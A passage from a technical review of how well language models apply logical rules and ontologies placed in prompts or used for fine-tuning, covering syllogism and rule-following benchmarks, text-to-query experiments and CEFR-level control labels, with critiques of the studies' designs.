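For the syntax test, the researchers took 150 axioms from five published ontologies and made a faulty copy of each, for example by changing ∃TeachesTo to ∃∃TeachesTo. For the contradiction test, they took 67 minimal inconsistent sets from two ontologies and made a consistent copy of each by deleting one axiom. Models had to say whether each axiom was well formed and whether each set was consistent. The published precision and recall, for prompts without instructions, work out to these shares of correct answers:

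| Test | Items | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting faulty syntax | 300 | 92% | 98% | 61% | 50% |
| Spotting contradictions, simpler ontology | 58 | 97% | 95% | 72% | 50% |
| Spotting contradictions, more complex ontology | 76 | 63% | 66% | 55% | 50% |

GPT-4o could read the notation almost perfectly, yet it missed many contradictions written in it.

On subclass chains, GPT-4o confirmed all 375 statements that the reasoner HermiT had derived from five ontologies. Every statement was true, so a model that always answered yes would also have scored 100%.

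Wang and colleagues therefore wrote five small ontologies that used names like C₁ and R₁, so that general knowledge would not help. The models did well on plain chains, such as inferring C₁ ⊑ C₃ from C₁ ⊑ C₂ and C₂ ⊑ C₃. They did poorly when a subclass had to inherit disjointness, as in inferring C₁ ⊑ ¬C₄ from C₁ ⊑ C₂ and C₄ ⊑ ¬C₂. Explaining the rule in the prompt, with or without examples, made little difference. Ann's doctor would need this inference to conclude that doxycycline, a tetracycline, is not a penicillin, given the axiom that no penicillin is a tetracycline.

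### Negation in newer models

Later tests of negation mostly use syllogisms, which have two premises and a conclusion built from "all", "no", "some" and "some are not". A "no" premise is a disjointness axiom written in English.

Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, gave 14 models 160 syllogisms and asked whether each conclusion followed. Forty were originals, and the rest were copies with nonsense words, swapped premises or both. In one nonsense item, the premises are "all blargs are zimons" and "all glorps are blargs", and the conclusion, "some zimons are not glorps", does not follow. Six models scored above 95%, led by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 99.6%. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, scored 51.9%, slightly below the 52.5% it would have scored by always answering "invalid". In *A Syllogistic Probe*, by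 Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026), GPT-5 made no mistakes on 9,600 syllogisms by the standards of modern logic.

So the claim that models are bad at negation is out of date for strong models on short arguments, though it still holds for small models. A syllogism has only two premises, far fewer than an ontology contains, and syllogisms leave out most of what description logic can express about relations. A perfect score on them therefore doesn't show that a model would find the contradictions GPT-4o missed.

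### "Only", "all" and things that do not exist

In OWL, "only" does not imply "some", so the axiom that allergic patients have prescriptions only for things other than penicillins is true even of a patient with no prescriptions. In everyday English, "Ann takes only generic drugs" normally means that she takes some.

Zang and colleagues tested the same issue with "all" rather than "only". In Aristotle's logic, "all unicorns are mammals" implies that some unicorns are mammals, because the things under discussion are assumed to exist. This inference is invalid in modern logic, including OWL. Of the 24 forms of syllogism in the test, 15 are valid in both logics and nine are valid only if the things exist, so a model that accepted all 24 would score 62.5% by the modern standard.

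Claude Sonnet 4.5, in English, scored 92.5% on syllogisms about things that exist and 78.4% on syllogisms about things that don't. Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.0% and 64.0%, and the lower score is close to what it would get by accepting every syllogism. GPT-5 scored 100%. A low score on syllogisms about things that don't exist may reflect a different convention about whether "all" implies existence, rather than poor reasoning. Anyone who pastes OWL axioms into a prompt should therefore state that "all" and "only" do not imply existence.

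### Rules that contradict what the model has learned

An ontology may contain rules that conflict with what a model learned in training, because the organization has its own definitions or the facts have changed. Syllogisms can also test whether a model applies rules that conflict with what it learned. "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk" is valid, but its conclusion is false. "All things with an engine need oil; cars need oil; therefore cars have engines" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow from the premises. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) reports that models, like people, reason better when logic and belief agree.

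Poddar and colleagues compared accuracy on syllogisms where the two agree and on syllogisms where they conflict. The last row below is calculated from their published item counts.

| | Logic and belief agree | Logic and belief conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0% | 35.2% |
| Always answering "invalid" | 78% | 26% |

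The test design exaggerates the Llama models' gaps, which look like strong belief bias. Nonsense conclusions counted as unbelievable, which made 58 of the 78 conflicting items valid and 64 of the 82 agreeing items invalid. A model that rejected every syllogism would therefore appear heavily biased even if belief had no effect on its answers. Llama 3.2 3B rejected 84% of the valid syllogisms, so much of its gap probably comes from a tendency to reject. This objection does not apply to the near-perfect scores at the top.

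The 2026 competition SemEval Task 11 has a better design. Its 960 syllogisms are balanced across the four combinations of valid or invalid and believable or unbelievable (*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, 2026).

Asking for step-by-step reasoning does not reliably remove the bias. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a model reasoned from "all cows are mammals" and "some mammals are not birds" to "no birds are cows". The conclusion is true, but the premises don't support it.

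### Many written rules at once

Real rulebooks are longer and messier than syllogisms. *RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) contains 816 problems based on 95 rules about airline baggage fees, US income tax and transactions between basketball teams. Each prompt included the rules for its domain, which could run to 20,000 tokens. The models had to calculate an amount or decide whether a transaction was allowed. Guessing would score close to zero on the tax and baggage problems because their answers are amounts.

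OpenAI's o1-preview solved 19% of the hardest tax problems without a worked example, and the other five models, all from 2024, solved none. In the tax and baggage problems, the models never applied an irrelevant rule, but they often left out a relevant one, especially one that applies only in some cases. For example, one bag was overweight, which costs $200, and oversize, which costs $30. The airline charges only the higher fee, but a model added the two and answered $230. One such mistake usually makes the final amount wrong.

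Newer models do much better than o1-preview, which solved 119 of the 300 tax problems. Xiao and Cai (2026) ran three of them on the same problems in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*. They also found that the program that produced the answer key did not apply an instruction to enter zero when a subtraction gave a negative result. Correcting this changed 27 of the 300 reference answers.

| Tax problems solved, of 300 | Original key | Corrected key |
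|---|---|---|
| GPT6 Luna | 241 | 261 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 209 | 224 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 195 | 220 |

Another benchmark had a worse fault. Its scoring program deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as 25,948,713. It accepted only 8 or 9 of each model's 96 answers to tax questions. After Xiao and Cai fixed the program, it accepted 87 to 91 of the same answers, with a tolerance of about 10%. A low score on a test of rule-following may therefore reflect a faulty test.

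Models still fail many hard cases. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks on taxes, baggage fees, housing law and immigration appeals, with a hard subset selected from each domain. The researchers tested eight general-purpose models, most from 2025. The best model scored 44.4% on the 35 hard tax calculations, where chance is again near zero. On 78 hard yes-or-no questions about housing law, no model reached 47 on macro-F1, a score that averages performance on the two answers and would be about 50 for random guessing. Scores can fall below chance because the researchers chose these questions for their difficulty.

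Finding the right rule is part of the problem. *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) lets models look up statutes as needed instead of reading them all first. This raised the best scores on the hard subsets, but weaker models often got worse at calculations and used far more tokens. The RuleWorld benchmark, introduced in *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (2026), could help locate such failures because it has separate questions for applying one rule, applying several side by side, and chaining rules so that one supplies the premise of the next.

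### Formal notation or plain English?

Wording matters fairly little, at least for capable models. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote tables of fees and tax rates as "if-then" sentences, the models overlooked fewer rules, but their final answers hardly improved. In *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026), GPT-5 judged all 256 syllogisms correctly when long random symbols replaced the words, and 255 when the words were meaningful.

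The choice among formal notations may matter more. In *Beyond Statistical Parroting*, Babaei Giglou, Burbach and colleagues put a small ontology about pizza into prompts in four formats and asked six Llama and Qwen models 51 questions. Five of the six did best with RDF/XML, a verbose format meant for machines, rather than Manchester syntax, which reads almost like English. Llama 3.3 70B scored 55.2% with RDF/XML, 48.1% with Manchester syntax and 39.7% with OWL functional syntax. These scores are a reason to try several formats, but the ranking is not reliable because they measure similarity to a reference answer, and a wrong answer can be very similar to a right one.

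A model can also translate English rules into a formal language and run a program to derive the conclusions. On the hard baggage problems in DeonticBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 6.2% right when it answered directly and 85.8% when it wrote programs in Prolog, a logic programming language, after seeing worked examples. Without the examples, its Prolog programs got 5.7% right, so the formal language alone did not help. On the hard tax calculations, the model did better answering directly (41.2%) than writing Prolog with examples (21.6%).

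### Having a skill and using it

All these tests put the rules next to a question that is plainly about them. A model that can't derive a rule's consequences here is unlikely to do so in a harder setting. A model that passes has the skill, but it may still fail to apply Ann's allergy rule fifty messages later, when the doctor argues back or asks for a discharge letter. It may also agree that "whales walk" follows from the premises and then describe whales swimming when asked to write about them.

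Other material in the prompt can make models less accurate even in a short task. Zhou and colleagues found that adding irrelevant rules lowered accuracy significantly. Xiao and Cai tested models on 69 questions about how much of a couple's property creditors could take. Given only the law and the facts, Haiku 5.5, GPT6 Luna and Gemma 4 each answered all 69 correctly. Xiao and Cai then added intermediate amounts from a published benchmark, some of them too low, and presented them as steps already solved. The law and the facts were still in the prompt, but Luna's score fell to 66, Gemma's to 65 and Haiku's to 50.

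## Experiments that put ontologies in the prompt

Strong models now apply a few written rules almost perfectly when the question is plainly about those rules. But people who put an ontology in a prompt usually want the model to follow its rules while doing another task, such as writing a database query or replying to a customer. In the experiments published so far, adding ontology text usually improves the results. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the rules, because the prompts without an ontology usually contained less information and the researchers counted correct answers rather than broken rules.

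### From an ontology to a prompt

A small ontology can go into the prompt whole, but for a larger one, software has to select the relevant part. It usually matches words in the request to class names and then adds related classes, such as the direct neighbors of each match. If Ann's doctor asks for "an antibiotic for Ann's chest infection", the request contains neither "penicillin" nor "allergy", so the software must also match words in Ann's record, or it will leave the allergy rule out of the prompt. A stricter method, module extraction, finds a set of axioms with the same consequences for the chosen terms as the whole ontology. None of the papers in this section reports using it.

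The selected axioms then have to become text. In Turtle, a common file format for triples, Ann's allergy rule looks like this:

```
:PenicillinAllergic rdfs:subClassOf [
  a owl:Restriction ;
  owl:onProperty :hasPrescriptionFor ;
  owl:allValuesFrom [ a owl:Class ; owl:complementOf :Penicillin ] ] .
```

The English version is shorter, and a doctor can check it. Some systems list only the names of classes and relations, which saves space but leaves out the rule.

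A reasoner can also add conclusions, so the model doesn't have to derive them. This should help with steps that some models have failed at, such as inheriting disjointness from a superclass. Somebody has to choose the useful ones, because even a tiny ontology entails infinitely many conclusions. The record must also be consistent, since in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction. For example, Ann's original record, which included the amoxicillin prescription, would imply that doxycycline is a penicillin.

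With that prescription deleted, the prompt might be:

> Choose one drug for the patient and obey every rule. "Every" and "only" do not imply that anything exists.
>
> Rules: Every amoxicillin product is a penicillin. Every doxycycline product is a tetracycline. Nothing is both a penicillin and a tetracycline. A patient with a penicillin allergy has prescriptions only for things that are not penicillins.
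>
> Conclusions from the reasoner: No doxycycline product is a penicillin. A patient with a penicillin allergy has no prescription for an amoxicillin product.
>
> Record: Ann has a penicillin allergy and a bacterial chest infection.
>
> Available drugs: amoxicillin, doxycycline. If neither is suitable, write "none".

The last step is to fit all this into the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once. Ann's rules take a few lines, but a full clinical ontology can have hundreds of thousands of classes.

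### The enterprise database benchmark

The most cited result comes from *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs* (Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob, 2023), which tested GPT-4 on 43 questions about an insurance company's data. Each question was asked with two different prompts. One contained the definitions of 13 database tables, and GPT-4 had to write a query in SQL, the standard language for such tables. The other contained an OWL ontology of the same business, and GPT-4 had to write a query in SPARQL. Neither prompt included examples. An answer counted as correct if the query returned the same data as an expert's query.

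| Questions | SQL on the tables | SPARQL on the knowledge graph |
|---|---|---|
| All 43 | 16.7% | 54.2% |
| Simple, up to four tables | 25.5% | 71.1% |
| With calculations, up to four tables | 37.4% | 66.9% |
| Simple, more than four tables | 0% | 35.7% |
| With calculations, more than four tables | 0% | about 39% |

In SQL, GPT-4 never answered 27 of the 43 questions correctly in any run. With the knowledge graph, this happened for only five.

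This is an early result for a model that is now very old, and the two conditions differed in more than the prompt. The knowledge graph was a view of the same tables, and software translated each SPARQL query into SQL using a mapping, a file that links every table and column to the ontology. With the graph, GPT-4 therefore had to understand the business but not how the company stored its data. Sequeda and colleagues concede that one could call the result predictable, because the graph side held all the required context, but reply that nobody had measured the size of the effect. All three worked for data.world, the company whose software ran the queries.

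They measured accuracy, not violations of the ontology, but also inspected the failed queries by hand. The SQL queries contained invented column names, values that did not exist and wrong links between tables. The SPARQL queries contained no invented classes or relations, but they followed wrong paths through the ontology or reversed relations. Reversing a relation breaks a domain or range axiom that was in the prompt. So GPT-4 kept to the ontology's vocabulary more reliably than to its rules. These errors led Allemang and Sequeda to develop their query check, which raised accuracy to 72.55%.

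Newer models have closed much of the gap. Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, reran 11 of the questions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. As an alternative to plain SQL, they used a semantic layer, a catalog of business measures and the relations between them. The model picks items from the catalog, and software writes the query.

| 11 questions, original tables | GPT-4 (2023) | Both newer models (2026) |
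|---|---|---|
| Plain SQL | 32.7% | 64.5% |
| Semantic layer | 60.5% | 72.7% |

The semantic layer's lead shrank from 28 percentage points to 8. It still failed on three questions that the catalog could not express, returning an error message for each. Both models scored 100% on the other eight. After a model added three combined tables to cover the missing questions, the semantic layer scored 98% to 100% and plain SQL 84% to 90%. Ganz and Perigaud work for dbt Labs, which sells the semantic layer. The semantic layer is also a program that writes queries, not an ontology in a prompt.

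*Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau, 2026) comes closer to testing the text alone. In a paired test of three leading models, a document explaining the business's terms accounted for essentially all the significant variation in results, while the choice of model made no significant difference. Rumiantsau interprets this to mean that the document changes what the model has to do and does not make it more capable. This seems right, because if a company's "revenue" excludes refunds, a model can't work that out from column names. But the same argument applies to any document that contains the definition, whether or not it is written as an ontology.

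### Selecting context for a chatbot

*Ontology-driven context engineering for semantically-aware chatbot responses* (Peixoto, Silva and colleagues, 2025) tested different ways for software to select from the same ontology. The researchers worked with a Brazilian payment company whose chatbot had given wrong or irrelevant answers even though its reference documents contained the right information. The published results cover 12 conversations in which this happened.

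The ontology has 101 classes. Each class has a type from a general-purpose ontology, such as "event", "role" or "phase", and each type has rules about which other classes to select with it. For example, "wife" is a role that exists only through a marriage, so software that selects "wife" should also select "marriage" and "husband". Peixoto and colleagues call selection by these rules "deep semantics". Their "light" methods ignore the types and follow only the links between classes.

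In one example, a customer has sent the required documents, but the company has not approved the account. The software matches "required documents" and "account activation" to classes in the ontology. There, activation depends on an earlier event, validation, which depends on a good-quality photo. The software adds these classes, writes their relations in English and puts the text in the prompt. The model can then tell the customer to check the photo or take a new one.

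Each method produced 30 answers per conversation with a version of GPT-4. Experts graded the answers against a reference answer without knowing which method had produced them. Five of the eight methods show the pattern:

| How the software selected classes | Classes added, on average | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path between matched classes | 1.7 | 20% |
| Direct neighbors of matched classes | 7.2 | 36% |
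| Neighbors and their neighbors | 20.0 | 31% |
| Sets prepared by experts for typical problems | 17.0 | 62% |
| Rules for each type (deep semantics) | 6.6 | 81% |

Without the ontology, the model was right at most 3% of the time. That figure is a poor baseline because the researchers picked conversations where the chatbot had failed.

Amira Mouakher, in a published review of the first version of the paper by Peixoto, Ferreira and colleagues, objected that the experiment did not control for prompt length and that compact prompts might do better anyway. The revised paper's results partly address this objection. Direct neighbors added about as many classes as deep semantics but led to less than half as many correct answers, so the choice of classes must matter too.

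A more serious problem is that Peixoto and colleagues built the ontology from the same failed conversations and made sure it contained everything the reference answers mentioned. The experiment therefore shows how well software can find the right passage in an ontology known to contain it, which is easier than handling a new question. Marion Schaeffer, another reviewer, asked why the company should not put the experts' answers directly into the prompt, an alternative that nobody tested.

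One detail also casts doubt on the figures. In one conversation, four of the methods added no classes, so all four should have sent the model the same prompt, yet they scored 0%, 0%, 80% and 90% over 30 runs each. Chance cannot explain such a spread, so either the prompts or the grading differed in a way the paper doesn't explain.

The study measured accuracy and had little to do with compliance, because the model had no formal constraint to obey. The rules about roles and events guided the software's selection, and the model received only statements such as "Pix is registered in the Pix interface" (Pix is Brazil's instant payment system).

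### Extracting facts about irradiated materials

In *Extracting Ontology-Compliant Knowledge from Scientific Text Describing Irradiated Materials*, Sbodio, Martínez Galindo and colleagues (2026) put a whole ontology in the prompt. They gave models passages from papers on metals for fusion reactors and asked them to write the facts as triples that fit the ontology. The ontology has 14 classes and 38 relations, and it covers defects, such as missing atoms, and their energies. It includes domains and ranges, as well as functional constraints, which limit a relation to one value per subject.

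The researchers tested six openly available models on 111 passages. They varied the ontology's format, the instructions, whether the prompt included 15 worked examples, and whether a program cleaned up the output, which gave 168 combinations. To score an output, they counted the edits needed to turn it into the graph that experts had approved:

distance = edits from output to reference / (edits to delete the output + edits to build the reference)

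An output succeeded on the strict measure if its distance was under 0.1. The best combination succeeded 45.9% of the time with examples and 15.3% without.

Even 15.3% is less than it seems. Fourteen of the 111 passages contained nothing relevant, so a program that never extracted anything would score 12.6%. The best result without examples was three passages better than that. The following results all come from prompts with detailed instructions, and a program cleaned up the output each time:

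| Strict success rate | Full ontology, no examples | Names only, with examples | Full ontology, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 12.6% | 32.4% | 40.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.6% | 27.0% | 30.6% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 8.1% | 10.8% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.0% | 34.2% | 40.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.8% | 33.3% | 36.0% |
| Mistral Large | 7.2% | 40.5% | 40.5% |

Adding examples to the full ontology raised the scores by 4 to 33 points. Replacing a bare list of class and relation names with the full ontology, including its constraints, raised them by 0 to 8 points. The second comparison is the closest these studies come to measuring what the axioms add, and the effect is small. Examples also show the intended structure, so the axioms may add little beyond them.

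Sbodio and colleagues did not test a prompt without an ontology. The reference graphs may also favor prompts with examples, because experts made the graphs by correcting the output of a model that had received the same kind of prompt. However, the scoring can understate performance, because it accepts only exact matches and counts a correct synonym as an error.

Format mattered less than examples. On the strict measure, the differences between Turtle and BAML, a compact language for describing data types, were not statistically significant. With a more lenient threshold of 0.2 and no examples, BAML did better than Turtle. Detailed instructions improved results with Turtle when the prompt also had examples.

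The study's title refers to compliance, but its score measures similarity to a reference graph and does not count broken constraints. Sbodio and colleagues report that models still broke constraints occasionally. For instance, the ontology allows only one type per defect, but Mistral Large described a single defect as both an "interstitial cluster" (extra atoms) and a "vacancy cluster" (missing atoms), even with the full ontology and the examples in its prompt. An OWL reasoner might not flag this as an error, because under the open-world reading it would infer that the two names refer to the same type unless the ontology stated that they differ.

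### The same ontology as text and as a guide to action

The best-controlled of these comparisons is *AgentOnto*, which Pan, Zuo and colleagues (2027) wrote for a conference. They tested GPT-5.6 Terra on 606 requests about two public datasets, one on countries' development and one on air quality in the United States. The model should have answered 456 of the requests, asked for clarification on 58 and declined the 92 that the data could not support.

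The ontology lists entities and relations, defines measures and the conditions for using them, and links everything to database tables. It does not use description logic, and no reasoner runs. In the simplest condition with an ontology, the model received it as text and wrote a query directly. In the AgentOnto condition, the model first wrote a plan that referred to entries in the ontology. Software then checked that the entries existed and that the plan met the conditions for each measure. If the plan passed, and only then, software used the links to turn it into a query.

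| What the model received | Correct, development data | Correct, air quality | Wrong among answers returned (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table definitions | 37.9% | 8.6% | 80.1% |
| Business documents | 45.4% | 34.9% | 67.3% |
| Ontology as text | 43.6% | 59.3% | 50.9% |
| Same ontology, also used for planning, checking and writing the query | 93.6% | 98.1% | 5.5% |

The last two rows have the same inputs, so extra information cannot explain the rise in the average from 51.4% to 95.9%. A current model with the right ontology in its prompt still returned wrong answers about half the time, and every wrong answer came from a query that ran without an error. But AgentOnto added planning, checking and automatic query writing all at once, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

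The comparison with documents is less even because Pan and colleagues built the ontology from the database and a set of solved examples as well as the documents. The ontology prompt did far better than the documents on air quality but slightly worse on development data. Rewriting knowledge as an ontology therefore did not reliably improve results when the model only read it as text.

The links to the database were essential. The AgentOnto procedure handled only 16% to 22% of requests correctly when given ontologies without them. In a separate test, the complete system, which had to build its own ontology first, reached 87.5%, compared with 55.0% for the best rival.

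Here too, the main score is accuracy. The procedure enforces the checked rules, since a plan that breaks one never runs. A related model, GPT-5.6 Sol, helped construct the reference answers, so those answers could favor systems that interpret requests as OpenAI's models do.

### How prompt ontologies fail

Sometimes the model's output violates an axiom that is in the prompt. In the insurance ontology, a claim is against a "policy coverage detail", which belongs to a policy. Allemang and Sequeda often saw GPT-4 link the claim directly to the policy, which they attribute to its background knowledge about insurance. In another query, the model included the coverage detail but connected it wrongly.

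A newer model still makes occasional mistakes. Pan and colleagues tested what happened when someone corrected a faulty definition, for example by supplying a missing rule. GPT-5.6 Terra got 26 of 29 affected requests right when the correction was pasted into later prompts as text, and all 29 when it was in the ontology and the full AgentOnto procedure was used. Three failures in 29 may be tolerable in a sales report but would not be on Ann's ward.

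Too much context can also hurt. In the chatbot study, adding neighbors of neighbors retrieved 60% of the classes that experts considered relevant, compared with 46% for deep semantics, but it also retrieved many irrelevant ones, and only 31% of the answers were correct. Sbodio and colleagues added the ontology's list of known materials, defects and methods to prompts that already had examples. In the Turtle prompts with detailed instructions, this raised Llama 3.3's score from 40.5% to 45.9% but lowered gpt-oss-120b's from 40.5% to 31.5%. Prompt context may also work differently in a large scientific database such as UniProt, which Orzechowski and colleagues tested. Some systems in use reveal the ontology step by step to keep prompts short.

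The opposite problem occurs when the software selects the wrong part of the ontology, or nothing. In seven of the 12 chatbot conversations, the shortest-path method added nothing. It collects the classes between two matched classes, so it has nothing to add when the software matches only one. In one of the seven, the single match was so common that it brought in 42 classes from the experts' prepared sets. Deep semantics did worst on this conversation, adding two classes and being right 27% of the time, while direct neighbors added eight and were right 90% of the time. If nothing matches, Peixoto and colleagues let the model answer without the ontology. On a hospital ward, this fallback would need a warning, because an answer written without Ann's allergy rule can look just like one that used it.

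Ambiguous or unfamiliar terms cause some of these selection errors. Peixoto and colleagues link a word to a class if their spelling similarity is at least 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. "Penicillamine", a drug for Wilson's disease that is not an antibiotic, would match "penicillin" with a score of 0.95. "Augmentin", a brand that contains amoxicillin, would match neither "amoxicillin" nor "penicillin" unless someone had entered it as a synonym. Models can also confuse similar terms when the prompt contains the right text. Without examples, Mistral Large recorded a count of missing atoms under "defect size", although the ontology has a separate relation for it.

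Sometimes a request is unclear, and the model should ask for clarification. In Pan and colleagues' benchmark, only about three quarters of the requests should have been answered immediately, but the four existing query-writing systems they tested returned results for 92% to nearly 100% of the requests.

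## Experiments that train models to obey ontology labels

A system can give the model only a reasoner's conclusion, as a control label such as "A1" for beginner's English, instead of an ontology to read. Gendron and colleagues fine-tuned seven small open models to follow such labels, with limited success. After training, the best model wrote at the requested level of English 26% of the time, compared with the 17% expected from picking one of the six levels at random.

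### Control labels before ontologies

Control labels are older than today's chatbots. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text and put a code for the source, such as "Wikipedia" or "Reviews", in front of every training sequence. An ordinary language model learns the probability of a text x. CTRL learns its probability given a code c:

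p(x | c) = Π p(x_i | x_1 … x_{i−1}, c)

The code therefore influences every token, including the first. When the text had to begin with "A knife", the code "Horror" produced a scene with screams and a spider, and "Reviews" produced a customer's praise for the knife and a rating of 4.0.

CTRL's codes were easy to assign and reliable because the researchers knew where each text came from. Texts rarely come with a record of how difficult their English is, so a person or a program has to judge it. *Controlled Language Generation for Language Learning Items* (2022) used a classifier to predict the difficulty level of each training sentence and used the predictions as control codes. The classifier was meant for whole documents, so some of its labels for single sentences were probably wrong.

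Gendron and colleagues add an ontology that defines the labels and determines which one to request next. Unlike OntoTune, their method doesn't teach the model the ontology's content.

### Turning levels of English into ontology classes

The levels come from the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages (CEFR), which runs from A1 and A2 (basic) through B1 and B2 (independent) to C1 and C2 (proficient). The official level descriptions use phrases such as "can produce simple connected texts", which a reasoner cannot test.

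Gendron, Guibon and d'Aquin (2025), in *Towards Ontology-Based Descriptions of Conversations with Qualitatively-Defined Concepts*, replaced these descriptions with measurements. They computed 44 features of news texts that experts had labeled by level, then trained a decision tree, a classifier that sorts texts by a series of yes-or-no questions. The tree asks at most five questions about any text and uses only six of the features. The most important is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which roughly matches a year of American schooling:

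grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

The others are two more readability formulas, average word length, the share of words that are pronouns, and MTLD, a measure of how varied the vocabulary is. Each path through the tree becomes part of a class definition in OWL. Slides by Gendron and colleagues show some of the paths:

| Flesch-Kincaid grade | Further condition | Class |
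|---|---|---|
| 10.07 to 11.36 | none | B1 |
| 11.36 to 13.10 | MTLD up to 223 | B1 |
| 11.36 to 13.10 | MTLD above 223 | B2 |
| 15.57 to 18.41 | more than 5% pronouns | C1 |
| 15.57 to 18.41 | at most 5% pronouns | C2 |
| above 18.41 | none | C2 |

None of the six features measures whether a learner is likely to know a word. In one sample answer for the label A1, a trained model wrote that trees "absorb carbon dioxide and emit oxygen". The answer's grade is only about 5 because its sentences are short, but few beginners would understand it.

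### One turn through the pipeline

The paper illustrates the method with a conversation about machine learning. Its first turn goes as follows:

1. The user asks, "What is machine learning?" Software computes the features of this question. Its grade is about 3.7, and the ontology's definitions place it in class A1.
2. The strategy in the ontology sets the level of the conversation to the highest level the user has expressed so far. The reasoner, Pellet, infers that the next utterance should be A1.
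3. The system adds the label [ProficiencyLevel: A1] to the prompt.
4. The fine-tuned model replies that machine learning is "a subset of artificial intelligence that involves the use of algorithms" to learn from data.
5. Software computes the features of the reply, and the ontology classifies it as C2.

The reasoner requested the easiest level, and the model produced the hardest.

The reasoner Pellet correctly derives what the strategy requires for the level the software detected, but that level may be wrong. For example, the system would treat an engineer who asks "What is machine learning?" as a beginner.

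The strategy makes some of these errors permanent, because the level can rise during a conversation but never fall. If the classifier rates a message too high 17% of the time, which is half its error rate on news texts, and its errors are independent, there is an 84% chance that it rates at least one of ten messages too high. The conversation can then stay too difficult until it ends.

A strategy this simple doesn't need an ontology, since one line of ordinary code can find the highest of several levels. Gendron and colleagues did not compare their system with one that computes the same labels without an ontology, so their results show only how well models follow labels. The reasons to use an ontology are instead that people can read and change the strategy, and that a reasoner can check it for contradictions.

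### Training on wrapped text

The training data for the level task were 10,004 single sentences and 37,415 lines of everyday dialogue. The researchers used the ontology's definitions to label each one and put the label on both sides:

> [ProficiencyLevel:A1] Deforestation is when we cut many trees. [ProficiencyLevel:A1]

They then fine-tuned the models with LoRA to predict this text token by token. The opening label teaches the model what kind of text should follow, and the closing label teaches it to recognize the level of what it has just written. In use, the closing label comes after the reply and can't affect it, so the label can help only through what the model learned in training, and software deletes it. The researchers tried several label placements, and putting a label at both ends worked best.

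The second task was to control the "polarity profile", which combines polarity (positive, neutral or negative) with emotional load (emotional or not) to give six classes. Two neural classifiers assign the classes.

The strategy for this task is meant to encourage debate. If the user is positive, the agent should be negative and equally emotional. If the user is negative and emotional, the agent should support the user's view without emotion. If the user is negative but unemotional, the agent should be positive.

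### Results on seven models

For each test, the researchers gave the model a question and a label and classified the answer. The table shows results before and after fine-tuning. F1 combines the share of requests for a class that the model met with the share of its texts in that class for which the class had been requested. The figures are averages over the six classes. The mean error is the average distance between the requested and detected levels, so confusing A1 with B1 counts as 2.

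| Model | Level, F1 | Level, accuracy | Level, mean error | Polarity, F1 | Polarity, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.06 → 0.31 | 0.16 → 0.19 | 2.42 → 1.22 | 0.14 → 0.24 | 0.19 → 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.14 → 0.22 | 0.19 → 0.23 | 1.98 → 1.57 | 0.18 → 0.31 | 0.23 → 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.12 → 0.23 | 0.18 → 0.23 | 2.19 → 1.48 | 0.19 → 0.17 | 0.23 → 0.21 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.13 → 0.24 | 0.16 → 0.19 | 2.13 → 1.56 | 0.18 → 0.24 | 0.19 → 0.26 |
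| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.14 → 0.20 | 0.18 → 0.20 | 2.01 → 1.77 | 0.19 → 0.35 | 0.20 → 0.37 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 → 0.24 | 0.15 → 0.25 | 2.18 → 1.57 | 0.21 → 0.19 | 0.22 → 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B (distilled) | 0.14 → 0.23 | 0.14 → 0.26 | 1.65 → 1.40 | 0.17 → 0.44 | 0.22 → 0.48 |

Chance accuracy is about 0.17 on both tasks. Before training, the models scored near chance on levels, although the prompt explained what the requested level meant. Training improved every model on levels and five of the seven on polarity, where the F1 of Llama 3.2 and Mistral fell slightly.

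The mean errors are less encouraging than they look beside the accuracies. A model that ignored the label and always wrote at B1 would have a mean error of 1.5 if all levels were requested equally often, and four of the seven trained models did worse than that. Llama 3 8B clearly did better, at 1.22. Before training, its error was 2.42, close to the 2.5 it would get by always writing at one end of the scale. Training also made the Flesch-Kincaid grades of its answers differ between simple requests and medium or hard ones. It seems to have learned to distinguish roughly three levels of difficulty instead of six.

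Its F1 of 0.31 is the best on this task (the next best is 0.24), but it is doubtful because the paper's figures are inconsistent. The paper reports an accuracy of 0.19 and a lowest class score of 0.15. With equal numbers of requests per level, that lowest score and an average F1 of 0.31 would require an accuracy of at least 0.22. The paper also gives the spread of the six class scores as 0.01, which is impossible if they range from 0.15 to 0.44.

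Training also changed what some models wrote. The researchers scored how similar each trained model's answers were to the original model's. A score of 1 means that they differ no more than two of the original model's own answers do. Qwen scored 0.94 but learned the least about levels. DeepSeek, which had the highest accuracy, scored 0.20. This measure cannot distinguish an answer that is simpler, as requested, from one that has lost its content.

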